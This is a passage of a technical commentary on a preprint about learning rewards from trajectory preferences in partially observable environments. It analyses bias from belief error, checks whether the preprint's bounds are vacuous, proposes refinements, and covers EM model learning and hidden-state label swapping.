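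$$

The noise spreads the inputs out without changing the outcomes, so each unit of input seems to matter less.

The machine's features are also too spread out, but the cause is a systematic exaggeration and not random noise. The error model in *mecor* (2021), a software package for correcting measurement error, covers both. It takes the measured input to be $X^*=\theta_0+\theta_1X+U$, where $U$ has variance $\tau^2$. In a linear regression with no other inputs, the slope is then multiplied by

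$$
\frac{\theta_1\sigma_X^2}{\theta_1^2\sigma_X^2+\tau^2}.
$$

For the machine's pair, $\theta_1$ is $1.272/0.865=1.47$ and there is no noise, so the factor is 0.68. A learner that assumed the alarm was right only 60 per cent of the time would have $\theta_1=0.51$ and infer a weight of −3.95. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* draws the same distinction between random error in a single input, which pulls the estimate towards zero, and systematic error that depends on the true value, which can push it either way.

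The factor of 0.68 is exact when a single pair is repeated, because the learner can match that pair's log-odds perfectly. In general, logistic regression has no exact formula for this factor. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the attenuation factor is only an approximation in logistic regression, and the approximation requires a modest effect or a small error.

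Stefanski and Carroll (1985), in *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression*, worked out how small measurement errors bias the coefficients. The Framingham Heart Study motivated their work. In one group of middle-aged men in that study, about a quarter of the variation in blood pressure readings came from differences between readings of the same man. They show that regressing on the mismeasured inputs gives the wrong coefficients even with unlimited data. The coefficients usually shrink, but they can grow if most people in the data have a very high or very low risk. In their simulations the bias mattered more than sampling noise at 600 cases, and they advise against correcting for it in most small samples.

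Belief error is worse than zero-mean measurement error in one respect. When measurement errors average to zero, the leading bias is proportional to their variance, so an error one-tenth the size causes one-hundredth of the bias. A wrong filter produces the same error every time the same history occurs, so the bias is roughly proportional to the error itself. For example, the inferred weight is off by 0.09 if the learner takes the alarm's accuracy to be 71 per cent, and by 0.18 at 72 per cent.

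Belief error is also harder to correct than ordinary measurement error. Stefanski and Carroll estimate the size of the error from repeated blood pressure readings, and *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) stresses that every correction needs some information about how the measured value relates to the true one. But running the same filter again on the same record gives the same wrong belief, so the learner would need outside information, such as a few recordings in which a technician noted the machine's condition.

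With several features, belief error can also distort the learned weights of features that the learner measures perfectly. Suppose the log records energy use exactly and faulty machines use more energy. If the learner's beliefs track faults poorly, the regression may attribute part of the person's dislike of faults to energy use. This would not happen if the error only changed the scale, as in the single pair above.

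### From beliefs to features

Zolnouri and Cayci's Theorem 6.9 has to cover every pattern of belief error, so it works with sizes and not directions. The first step bounds the error in the features. If two beliefs differ by a total-variation distance $e$, their expected features differ by at most $2B_re$. Let $\epsilon_b$ bound the average belief error along each trajectory, as in the previous section. The error in one trajectory's summed features is then at most $2TB_r\epsilon_b$, and a comparison involves two trajectories, so

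$$
\|\Delta_i\|\le 4TB_r\,\epsilon_b,\qquad \Delta_i=\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i .
$$

For the machine's pair, the average belief error is 0.068 and $B_r=1$, which gives a bound of 0.81. The actual error is $1.272-0.865=0.41$. The bound is twice as large because it allows features to range from $-B_r$ to $B_r$, while the fault feature ranges only from 0 to 1. Subtracting one half from the feature at every step halves $B_r$ and makes the bound exact, without changing any feature difference. Centring the features also improves the curvature constant $\rho$.

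### A gradient that does not average to zero

The proof for exact features compares the curvature of the likelihood with its gradient at the true weights. The curvature half survives unchanged, since the perturbed features have the same maximum length as the exact ones. If $\tilde L$ is the average negative log-likelihood computed with perturbed features and $\tilde\Sigma$ is their covariance, then

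$$
\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}\le\frac2\rho\,\|\nabla\tilde L(\mu^\star)\|_{(\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}}+2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta .
$$

The gradient is

$$
\nabla\tilde L(\mu^\star)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(\sigma(\tilde\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)-y_i\big)\tilde\phi_i .
$$

Each bracket averages to zero with exact features but not with learned ones, because the labels follow $\sigma(\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)$, which uses the exact features $\phi_i$. In the machine example, the true weight and the learned features predict that the person will choose the two alarms 7.3 per cent of the time, but the actual rate is 15.1 per cent. The gradient at the true weight therefore settles near −0.10 instead of zero, and the likelihood peaks at a different weight. The self-normalised bound does not apply to this sum because it requires noise with mean zero.

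Zolnouri and Cayci deal with this by splitting the gradient into the *clean* gradient $\nabla L(\mu^\star)$, computed with exact features, and a remainder. For a single comparison the remainder is

$$
\big[\sigma(\tilde\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)-\sigma(\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)\big]\phi_i+\big[\sigma(\tilde\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)-y_i\big]\Delta_i .
$$

The first part is the error in the predicted probability. The slope of $\sigma$ is at most 1/4, the weights have length at most $r_\mu$ and $\phi_i$ has length at most $2TB_r$, so this part is at most $\tfrac12TB_rr_\mu\|\Delta_i\|$. In the second part the bracket lies between −1 and 1, which gives $\|\Delta_i\|$. Altogether the perturbation shifts the gradient by at most

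$$
4TB_r\,\epsilon_b\big(1+\tfrac12TB_rr_\mu\big)
$$

in ordinary length. The norm with $(\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}$ can enlarge this by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt\zeta$.

### Why the ridge term cannot be small

The clean gradient still has to fit into the argument. Its bound holds in a norm built from the exact covariance $\Sigma$, but the theorem measures error with $\tilde\Sigma$, the only covariance that the learner can compute. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the two matrices differ, in operator norm, by at most

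$$
\epsilon_\Sigma=16T^2B_r^2\,\epsilon_b(1+\epsilon_b).
$$

In a direction where the exact features vary but the perturbed ones hardly vary, noise that is small in one norm can be very large in the other. Adding $\zeta I$ to both matrices prevents this if $\zeta$ exceeds $\epsilon_\Sigma$. With $\zeta=c_\zeta\epsilon_\Sigma$ for some $c_\zeta>1$, switching norms introduces a factor of $\sqrt{c_\zeta/(c_\zeta-1)}$.

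Putting the pieces together gives Theorem 6.9. With probability at least $1-\delta_b-\delta_c$,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}\le{}&\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{c_\zeta}{c_\zeta-1}}\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{4T^2B_r^2}{\zeta d}\Big)+2\log\frac1{\delta_c}}\\
&+\frac{8TB_r\,\epsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt\zeta}\Big(1+\tfrac12TB_rr_\mu\Big)+2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta .
\end{aligned}
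$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the chance that some trajectory's belief error exceeds $\epsilon_b$, and $\delta_c$ is the chance of unusually misleading labels.

The first line is the statistical term, which falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The mismatch term comes from the distorted inputs, and the ridge term comes from the regularisation that the proof needs to handle those inputs. Both depend on $N$ only through $\epsilon_b$. When the belief error is small, $\zeta$ is proportional to $\epsilon_b$, so both terms are of order $\sqrt{\epsilon_b}$, and reducing the belief error by a factor of 100 reduces them only by a factor of 10.

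Zolnouri and Cayci work out how many comparisons are worth collecting. If $\epsilon_b$ is fixed, the statistical term falls to the level of the mismatch and ridge terms once $N$ is of order $1/\epsilon_b$, up to constants that include the dimension and $\rho$. Reaching a target error $\epsilon_\mu$ requires a number of comparisons proportional to $1/(\epsilon_\mu-\mathcal B)^2$, where $\mathcal B$ is the sum of the mismatch and ridge terms. The theorem does not guarantee an error below $\mathcal B$, however many comparisons are collected.

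The last two terms grow slowly with the size of the dataset because $\epsilon_b$ contains the $\log(N)/T$ remainder from the previous section, so it is only approximately true that more comparisons leave them unchanged.

### Is the bound informative?

The learner already knows that both $\tilde\mu$ and $\mu^\star$ lie in a ball of radius $r_\mu$. No feature difference is longer than $2TB_r$, so in the theorem's norm the two cannot be further apart than

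$$
2r_\mu\sqrt{4T^2B_r^2+\zeta}.
$$

The guarantee is vacuous unless it improves on this limit. Zolnouri and Cayci do not compare the two, but their simulation settings make it possible to do so. They use $TB_r=1$, $r_\mu=1$ and $c_\zeta=1.05$, which give $\rho=0.105$. The table omits the statistical term, which amounts to assuming unlimited trajectory comparisons and a fixed $\epsilon_b$.

| Belief error $\epsilon_b$ | Mismatch term | Ridge term | Sum | Limit from the ball alone |
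|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.10 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.15 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.30 | 13.4 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 6.5 |

The bound is vacuous at every belief error in the simulation. One might hope to rescue it with a better $\zeta$, since a larger value reduces the mismatch term. With $TB_r=r_\mu=1$ the bound beats the ball only if

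$$
\frac{12\,\epsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt\zeta}+2\sqrt\zeta<2\sqrt{4+\zeta},
\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad
\frac{12\,\epsilon_b}{\rho}<\frac{8\sqrt\zeta}{\sqrt{4+\zeta}+\sqrt\zeta}.
$$

The right-hand side increases with $\zeta$ but never reaches 4, so no choice of $\zeta$ makes the bound smaller than the limit from the ball unless $\epsilon_b<\rho/3$, or about 0.035. When $\epsilon_b$ is close to that value, $\zeta$ has to be very large, and the bound is then only slightly smaller. With $c_\zeta=1.05$, as in the simulation, the belief error has to be below about 0.013.

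These figures are also the most favourable, because they assume that the features vary along only one direction and that every feature difference has the maximum length. If the comparisons instead cover all five of the simulation's feature dimensions evenly, at the same maximum length, the limit from the ball is smaller and the belief error has to be below 0.007 for any $\zeta$.

A real filter would have trouble meeting even the weakest of these requirements under Zolnouri and Cayci's bound on belief error. Suppose the stability number $\alpha$ is 0.5, there are 1,000 comparisons and the belief bound holds with 95 per cent confidence. The remainder in $\epsilon_b$ is about $71/T$ even if the learned model is perfect. For the simulation's 10-step trajectories it would be 7.1, although a belief error cannot exceed 1. It falls to 0.035 only when $T$ is about 2,000, or about 3,300 with a million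 comparisons. Keeping $TB_rr_\mu$ at 1 over 2,000 steps also means that each step can contribute at most 0.0005 to the reward.

The result is similar for the machine's pair of trajectories. If we centre the feature, set $r_\mu=2$ and use the actual belief error of 0.068 instead of its bound, the mismatch term alone is about 510 when $\zeta$ is at its minimum. The ball limits the error to 8.2, and the actual error in the same norm is 1.3. Most of the excess comes from the worst-case constant $\rho$.

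Zolnouri and Cayci answer that a gap between the bound and observed errors "should not be interpreted as a failure", because the theorem is a high-probability guarantee built from conservative ingredients. They also present the three terms as a decomposition of an upper bound. Both points are fair, and nothing above suggests the theorem is false. But a learner in the simulated setting could not use it to certify anything about its estimate. In that setting, the theorem only identifies the sources of error and gives an upper limit on how each scales.

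### The reward-learning simulation

The simulation, experiment H.3 in the preprint, isolates the last step of the chain, without estimating a POMDP or running a filter. Zolnouri and Cayci generate exact belief features for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then perturb them so that the average belief error along each trajectory equals a set level. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the exact features, and the learner fits five weights using the perturbed features. The number of comparisons ranges from 10 to 50,000 and the belief error from 0.05 to 0.30. They report medians over 100 trials for each setting.

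The error in the theorem's norm falls as the number of comparisons grows, and for a given number it is generally larger when the belief error is larger. The error is below the theoretical bound at every setting, but this is uninformative because the bound also exceeds the largest error that any weight vector in the ball could have.

The increase with belief error is hard to interpret because the norm also changes. Zolnouri and Cayci tie $\zeta$ to $\epsilon_b$, so $\zeta$ rises from 0.88 to 6.55 across the tested levels. If the feature covariance is small compared with $\zeta$, the same error in the weights counts for up to 2.7 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. They also plot the ordinary distance between the weights, which avoids this problem. This distance also falls with more comparisons and tends to grow with larger perturbations, but the curves for different belief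 errors sometimes cross. They warn against reading much into the crossings because the theorem does not control this distance.

The simulation therefore supports the claim that perturbed features harm the estimate and that more labels remove only part of the error. It does not establish how much harm a wrong model does, because an experimenter can choose the pattern of the perturbations, whereas a filter's errors are a fixed function of the history, as with the exaggerated alarm. Two patterns with the same average size can affect the weights very differently, as random and systematic measurement errors do.

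### Making the bias linear in the belief error

The machine's bias was roughly proportional to its belief error, but the theorem's is proportional to the square root. The square root comes from the minimum size of $\zeta$, which the proof needs in case some direction is poorly covered. Suppose instead that the perturbed features vary in every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$ is some $\lambda>0$. The learner can check this from its own data. The matrix $\tilde\Sigma$ then does the work of the ridge: it limits how much the norm can enlarge the gradient error to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, and switching between the two covariances costs at most a factor of $\sqrt{1+\epsilon_\Sigma/\lambda}$. Now $\zeta$ can be as small as one likes, and the mismatch term becomes

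$$
\frac{8TB_r\,\epsilon_b}{\rho\sqrt\lambda}\Big(1+\tfrac12TB_rr_\mu\Big),
$$

which is linear in $\epsilon_b$ for a fixed $\lambda$. This refinement is not in the preprint, although it uses only the preprint's inequalities.

A different split of the gradient gives a linear term without any condition on coverage. (This argument is not in the preprint either.) Write $p_i=\sigma(\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)$ for the true choice probability and $\tilde p_i=\sigma(\tilde\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)$ for the one that the perturbed features imply. Then

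$$
\nabla\tilde L(\mu^\star)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(p_i-y_i)\,\tilde\phi_i+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\tilde p_i-p_i)\,\tilde\phi_i .
$$

The first sum is pure label noise multiplied by perturbed features. It has mean zero provided that the label depends on the two histories only through $\phi_i$, which is how Zolnouri and Cayci describe their preference model. The self-normalised bound therefore applies to it directly in the norm built from $\tilde\Sigma$, and the proof never has to compare the two covariances. In that same norm the second sum is at most the root-mean-square of $\tilde p_i-p_i$, because the norm divides by the variation of the very features that appear in the sum. Each of these probability errors is at most $\tfrac14r_\mu\|\Delta_i\|\le TB_rr_\mu\epsilon_b$. Hence, for any $\zeta>0$ chosen in advance,

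$$
\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}\le\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt N}\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{4T^2B_r^2}{\zeta d}\Big)+2\log\frac1{\delta_c}}+\frac{2TB_rr_\mu}{\rho}\,\epsilon_b+2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta .
$$

The ridge term no longer depends on belief error, and with $\zeta=1/N$ it vanishes as comparisons accumulate. In the simulation's setting, a belief error of 0.05 now contributes 0.95, compared with 8.0 for the theorem's last two terms combined. With enough comparisons, the bound can be tighter than the one the ball gives for belief errors up to about 0.21 in the most favourable case, and up to about 0.094 if the comparisons cover the five dimensions evenly. The factor $1/\rho$ remains, so the bound is still useless for long trajectories or strong preferences.

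### Averaging the belief error over comparisons

The second refinement concerns the $\log(N)/T$ remainder. Zolnouri and Cayci require every trajectory to have a small belief error, but a small average error is enough for their proof. The perturbation enters the gradient as an average of $\|\Delta_i\|$ over comparisons, so one badly filtered trajectory among thousands has little effect. The average is also enough for the covariance correction. Since $\phi_i$ and $\tilde\phi_i$ both have length at most $2TB_r$, the two covariances differ by at most $4TB_r$ times the average of $\|\Delta_i\|$.

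Let $\bar\epsilon_b$ be the belief error averaged over steps, trajectories and comparisons. Theorem 4.1 bounds its expected value by $m=c_b/(1-\alpha)$, if the learner estimated its model from separate data. The comparisons are independent and each contributes a number between 0 and 1, so Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives

$$
\bar\epsilon_b\le m+\sqrt{\frac{2m\log(1/\delta_b)}{N}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta_b)}{3N}
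$$

with probability at least $1-\delta_b$. The remainder now falls with $N$ and does not involve $T$. With 1,000 comparisons and 95 per cent confidence it is 0.001 for trajectories of any length, compared with $71/T$ before. The leading term is also half as large as in Corollary 4.7. So the remainder can indeed go, at the price of saying nothing about individual trajectories, which the reward estimate does not need.

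The two refinements do not combine for free. The new split of the gradient uses the root-mean-square of the probability errors, and a few trajectories with large belief errors raise this more than they raise the mean. In the worst case the root-mean-square belief error is the square root of $\bar\epsilon_b$, which brings the square root back. Coverage removes the difficulty. If the smallest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$ is $\lambda$, the mismatch term is at most

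$$
\frac{4T^2B_r^2r_\mu}{\rho\sqrt\lambda}\,\bar\epsilon_b ,
$$

which is linear in the average.

A favourable example shows the benefit. It keeps $TB_r=r_\mu=1$ and five features, and its comparisons cover all five directions as evenly and strongly as possible, so $\lambda=0.8$. It sets $\alpha=0.5$, with exact transitions and learned observation distributions that are off by at most 0.005. With 100,000 comparisons, $\zeta=0.002$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure for each of the two events, the mismatch term is 0.90, the statistical term 0.36 and the ridge term 0.09. Their sum of 1.35 is below the limit of 1.79 that the ball already gives, so the guarantee is informative, though not by much. For the same problem with 50-step trajectories, the remainder in $\epsilon_b$ in the original theorem would be 2.0, which would make the bound vacuous.

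To compute any of these versions, the learner needs upper limits on $\alpha$ and on the error of its model. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest using the worst values in the neighbourhood assumed to contain the learned model. A larger neighbourhood then gives a looser bound on the reward, and the neighbourhood's size depends on how well the learner can estimate a POMDP from recordings that never show the state.

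## Learning the model from trajectories without state labels

The bounds on belief error and reward error both start from the distance between the learned model's parameters $\Theta$ and the true ones $\Theta^\star$. If a technician had recorded the machine's condition at every step, the learner could count switches to estimate the switching probability and count correct readings to estimate the alarm's accuracy. Without those records, it has to guess the hidden states with a model it has not yet learned. (The machine's figures in this section are not from Zolnouri and Cayci's preprint.)

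### Expectation-maximisation

Suppose the learner has $M$ unlabelled trajectories of length $K$, with actions and observations but no states and no preferences. If $Y$ is the recorded part of a trajectory and $Z$ its sequence of hidden states, the likelihood of the record is

$$
P_\Theta(Y)=\sum_Z P_\Theta(Y,Z).
$$

The sum has a term for every possible state sequence, and its logarithm does not split into separate parts for transitions and observations. Expectation-maximisation (EM) avoids this problem by repeating two steps.

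In the expectation step, the learner uses its current model to compute the probability of each hidden state, and of each pair of successive states, given the whole record. The forward-backward algorithm does this in two passes, where the forward pass is the filter and the backward pass revises each belief using later observations. In the maximisation step, the learner treats these probabilities as fractional counts and chooses the parameters that fit them best. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next.

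EM can be very slow. Suppose each recording of the machine has only two readings, and the switching probability is fixed at its true value of 0.4. The initial estimate of the alarm's accuracy is 80 per cent, but the true value is 70 per cent. Under the initial model, the expected number of correct readings is 1.67 when the two agree and 1.52 when they differ. The real machine's readings agree 51.6 per cent of the time, so the new estimate of the alarm's accuracy is 79.8 per cent. Even with unlimited recordings, EM needs about 180 rounds to come within one percentage point of the true value, because the hidden states it infers in each round depend heavily on the previous estimate.

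The result also depends on the starting accuracy. EM converges to 70 per cent from any start between 50 and 100, and to 30 per cent from any start between 0 and 50. Both values fit the recordings equally well. If EM starts at exactly 50, it never moves, because the readings are uninformative under that model.

### The gradient version and its contraction

Zolnouri and Cayci replace the full maximisation with a single uphill step. Let $Q(\Theta_1,\Theta_2)$ be the average log-likelihood of states and observations under $\Theta_1$, when the expectation step uses $\Theta_2$ to fill in the states. With unlimited data, the update is

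$$
\Theta^{(t+1)}=\Theta^{(t)}+\eta\,\mathcal I_{\text{full}}^{-1}\,\nabla_1Q(\Theta^{(t)},\Theta^{(t)}),
$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla_1$ the gradient in the first argument. For the transition weights, this gradient adds up, over all steps, the features of the transitions that probably occurred minus the features that the model expected. It equals the gradient of the log-likelihood of the observations alone, so the method climbs the same likelihood as EM.

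The matrix $\mathcal I_{\text{full}}$ measures how much information about the parameters a trajectory would provide if someone had recorded its states. In a log-linear model it is a sum of feature covariances, which is why the method is called *covariance-preconditioned* gradient EM. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of this matrix gives longer steps in directions where the features vary little.

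The analysis follows Balakrishnan, Wainwright and Yu's *Statistical guarantees for the EM algorithm* (2014). They first study the updates with infinite data, then bound the difference that a finite sample makes. They show that, from a suitable starting point, a fairly small number of steps brings the estimate within statistical error of the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Zolnouri and Cayci apply the first half of this argument in Proposition 5.3. If the expectation step used the true model, the gradient would point back towards $\Theta^\star$, and a step with $\eta=1$ would remove nearly all of a small error. The learner uses its own model instead, so part of the error survives. The amount depends on

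$$
\nu_{\text{obs}}=\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathcal I_{\text{full}}^{-1/2}\,\mathcal I_{\text{obs}}\,\mathcal I_{\text{full}}^{-1/2}\big),
$$

where $\mathcal I_{\text{obs}}$ is the information that the observations provide without the states. The number $\nu_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of the information that remains in the worst direction. In a small enough neighbourhood of the truth, each iteration multiplies the error by at most about $1-\nu_{\text{obs}}$.

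The proposition therefore requires $\nu_{\text{obs}}>0$, meaning that every small change in the parameters changes the distribution of the observations. For long recordings of the machine with both probabilities unknown, $\nu_{\text{obs}}$ is about 0.0005, so halving the error in the worst direction takes about 1,400 iterations. The value is this small because the readings stay almost the same if the alarm becomes more accurate while the machine switches more randomly.

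### What a finite sample adds

Theorem 5.6 covers the practical case. The learner does not know $\mathcal I_{\text{full}}$, so it estimates the matrix from $M_0$ *pilot* trajectories, using a preliminary parameter estimate to fill in the states. It keeps this matrix fixed and computes every gradient from the other $M$ trajectories. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}$ bound the relative error of the estimated matrix, and let $\epsilon_Q$ bound the gap between the sample gradient and its infinite-data value throughout the neighbourhood. Then, with high probability,

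$$
\|\hat\Theta^{(t)}-\Theta^\star\|_{\text{full}}\le\sqrt{\frac{1+\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}}{1-\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}}}\;\hat\kappa^{\,t}\,\|\hat\Theta^{(0)}-\Theta^\star\|_{\text{full}}+\frac{\eta\,\epsilon_Q}{(1-\hat\kappa)(1-\varepsilon_{\text{cov}})} ,
$$

where the norm weights directions by $\mathcal I_{\text{full}}$ and $\hat\kappa<1$ is the factor by which each iteration shrinks the error.

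The first term vanishes as the iterations continue, but the second remains. The algorithm increases the likelihood of the $M$ observed trajectories, and the maximizer of that likelihood is near $\Theta^\star$ but not equal to it, so more iterations on the same data cannot remove the remaining error. An inaccurate pilot matrix slows convergence and enlarges the constants but does not change the maximizer, so $M_0$ need not grow with $M$.

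The theorem makes several demands on the data:

- The preliminary estimate and the starting point must both lie in a ball of radius $r$ around the truth. The error of the preliminary estimate also enters $\varepsilon_{\text{cov}}$ directly, and a larger pilot sample does not remove it.
- The preliminary estimate must come from data other than the pilot and estimation samples, because the proof treats it as fixed while those samples vary.
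- All trajectories must follow the same fixed sequence of actions. If the sequence never includes some action, the learner knows about that action only what the shared features imply.
- $M$ must be large enough that gradient noise cannot push an iterate out of the ball.
- The stability number $\alpha$ must be below 1, since the proof uses the filter bound to control the pilot matrix.

Lemma F.19 gives an explicit $\epsilon_Q$ of order $\sqrt{d_\Theta\log M/M}$, where $d_\Theta$ is the number of free parameters. The lemma counts each trajectory as a single random draw. If the information is spread evenly over the steps, recording longer trajectories does not reduce the resulting bound on the ordinary parameter error, even though they contain more information.

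The theorem's error bound is also pessimistic when $\nu_{\text{obs}}$ is small. With $\eta=1$, it divides the gradient noise by roughly $\nu_{\text{obs}}$. But the gradient is less noisy in directions where the observations carry little information, and a standard large-sample calculation gives an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{\nu_{\text{obs}}M}$. For the machine, this makes the theorem's bound about 45 times larger.

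### The experiment

Zolnouri and Cayci test the method in experiment H.2 on simulated POMDPs with 25 hidden states, 25 observations and 15 actions. They generate candidate models with $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6, screen them for well-behaved curvature and for contraction of the infinite-data iteration, and keep five, all with $\alpha$ close to 0.5. For each model they draw ten pairs of samples, with 25,000 pilot trajectories and 80,000 estimation trajectories of length 200. Every run starts inside the local ball.

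They scale the initial error to 1 and report medians. After 20 iterations, the error falls to about 0.42, compared with about 0.29 for the *population* iteration, which approximates unlimited data. The two curves are close at first, then the finite-sample curve levels off, as the theorem predicts. A version of the theoretical bound computed from the simulation falls to about 0.53. All 50 runs stay inside their balls.

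The population figure means that each iteration removes about 6 per cent of the error. The finite-sample figure is less encouraging, because about two-fifths of the initial error remains after 16 million observations, and that error was already small. Halving the remaining error would take about four times as many trajectories, since it scales as $1/\sqrt M$.

The bound of 0.53 is not the guarantee itself. The theorem requires the largest gradient error over the whole ball, and Zolnouri and Cayci use the largest value on a fixed grid of points, which they describe as a numerical diagnostic. The explicit formula in Lemma F.19 would not have worked here. With the experiment's ten observation weights and 80,000 trajectories, it gives an $\epsilon_Q$ of at least 1.5, however one sets its free parameter. The theorem needs $\epsilon_Q$ to be smaller than the ball's radius, which was between 0.25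 and 1.00. (This comparison is not in the preprint.)

They also caution that the experiment illustrates "a selected nonvacuous regime" and does not indicate how often an arbitrary POMDP falls into it. They do not report how many candidates failed the screening. The results show that the favourable regime exists. However, a learner in a real environment cannot run the same screening, because the screening requires the true parameters.

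### Finding a start near the truth

Spectral and moment-based methods, which could supply the preliminary estimate, work from the frequencies of short observation patterns and don't need a starting point. The machine has a simple version. Let $p$ be the alarm's accuracy, $q$ the switching probability, and $c_k$ the probability that two readings $k$ steps apart agree minus the probability that they differ. Then

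$$
c_k=(2p-1)^2(1-2q)^k,\qquad 1-2q=\frac{c_2}{c_1},\qquad (2p-1)^2=\frac{c_1^2}{c_2}.
$$

For the original machine, $c_1=0.032$ and $c_2=0.0064$. These values are so small that estimating both $p$ and $q$ with a standard error of about one percentage point takes roughly 13,000 trajectories of 200 readings each. If the machine switches with probability 0.1 instead, about 1,000 trajectories are enough, because the readings are more strongly related.

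This conflicts with the filter guarantee, which is strongest when the machine switches unpredictably. At $q=0.5$ the past has no influence, so $\kappa_P$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0, its best possible value. But the readings then look like fair coin tosses whatever the alarm's accuracy $p$, so $\mathcal I_{\text{obs}}$ is singular and no amount of data reveals $p$. The learner still needs $p$, because its belief in a fault after an alarm is exactly $p$. The persistent fault is much easier to learn, but $\alpha$ is 1.76 there, so the filtering and EM theorems don't cover it. The end-to-end guarantee therefore applies only when the past's influence fades quickly enough for the filter guarantee to hold but slowly enough for the model to be learned from the readings.

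### Hidden states have no names in the data

The formula for the alarm gives $(2p-1)^2$, which is the same for an accuracy of 0.7 as for 0.3. The model with accuracy 0.3 is the model with accuracy 0.7 with the names "sound" and "faulty" exchanged. In general, if a learner renames the hidden states and rearranges the transition and observation probabilities to match, every observation sequence keeps the same probability. A positive $\nu_{\text{obs}}$ does not rule out such a swap, because it excludes only small changes to the model that leave the data the same, and swapping states is a large change.

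Renaming the states does not affect predictions of observations, but it does affect a reward attached to named states. Under the swapped model, the belief in a fault is one minus the correct belief, so every feature difference changes sign. If the person's weight on a faulty step is −1, the regression returns +1, and the person appears to like faults. A planner that uses the same swapped model still chooses the right actions, because in that model the label "faulty" refers to the sound condition. The error causes harm when someone combines the learned weight with information about the real states, such as a technician's inspection report.

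With more states, swapping state labels can make the learned reward fit the preferences worse. Suppose a machine may be sound, worn or broken, with a severity feature of 0, 1 or 2. A model that swaps "worn" and "broken" gives a worn machine a severity of 2 and a broken one a severity of 1. No single weight on severity can then reproduce a preference that treats broken as twice as bad as worn. If each state had its own weight, the learner could compensate by swapping the weights for those two states.

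Zolnouri and Cayci avoid the problem by starting near the true model, which already fixes which state is which. They also assume that the learner knows the initial distribution, which can help too. Suppose the machine starts sound nine times in ten. The first reading is then quiet 53.2 per cent of the time if the alarm's accuracy is 0.7, and 46.8 per cent if it is 0.3. About 1,000 recordings are enough to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. If two states are equally likely at the start and the model treats them symmetrically, someone has to label them, perhaps by inspecting a few recorded machines.

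### Why there is no general guarantee

Even without the naming problem, some POMDPs are practically impossible to learn. One example is a lock with two buttons and a code of 20 presses. The display looks the same after every press, and a light comes on only if the whole code was correct. Each failed attempt rules out one of about a million codes, so a learner needs about half a million attempts on average, and each press added to the code doubles that number. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) cites known results that learning a POMDP takes an exponential number of samples in the worst case. A better algorithm or a faster computer cannot get round these limits, because they are limits on information.

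Positive results therefore apply to restricted classes of environments. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020) study *undercomplete* problems, which have no more hidden states than possible observations. Their algorithm uses observable operator models, which predict future observations by multiplying matrices, one for each action-observation pair, without having to identify the hidden states. To their knowledge, it was the first provably efficient algorithm for strategic exploration in a partially observable environment.

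Liu and colleagues also allow more hidden states than observations. They define *weakly revealing* POMDPs, a class that excludes environments whose observations are too uninformative, and show that the number of samples needed in this class grows only polynomially. Their algorithm combines maximum likelihood with optimism. It keeps the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, acts on the one that predicts the highest reward, and uses the resulting observations to discard models that overestimated it.

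Neither result can simply replace the EM step. Both concern a learner that chooses its own actions, while Zolnouri and Cayci's learner has recordings of one fixed action sequence. If nobody entered the lock's code, the recordings cannot reveal it. Maximum likelihood over all POMDPs also requires finding the global maximum of a function that may have many local maxima, and a bound on the number of samples does not limit the computing time. Finally, a model may predict observations well enough for good decisions while its states are mislabeled or unlabeled, but computing the reward features requires beliefs about particular states.

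Some recent methods do not estimate transition and observation probabilities in this way. Zolnouri and Cayci mention Deep Belief Markov Models, published in 2026, which use variational inference to learn how to infer and update beliefs. If such a method is trained only on unlabelled recordings, the names of the states must still come from another source.

### From unlabelled trajectories to reward error

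Corollary 6.11 joins the parts. The learner runs EM on one set of trajectories, filters an independent set of compared trajectories with the resulting model, and fits the reward. The comparisons may be at most one step longer than the trajectories used for EM. If $\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}$ is the bound on parameter error from Theorem 5.6, then up to curvature and logarithmic factors

$$
\|\tilde\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\tilde\Sigma+\zeta I}\;\lesssim\;\frac1{\sqrt N}+\frac{TB_r}{\sqrt\zeta}\,\epsilon_{b,\text{EM}}+r_\mu\sqrt\zeta ,
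$$

where $\epsilon_{b,\text{EM}}$ is the belief-error bound with a constant multiple of $\mathcal R_{\text{EM}}$ in place of $c_b$, and $\zeta$ depends on $\epsilon_{b,\text{EM}}$ as in Theorem 6.9. The guarantee fails with at most the sum of four probabilities, for the pilot matrix, the EM gradients, the beliefs and the preference labels.

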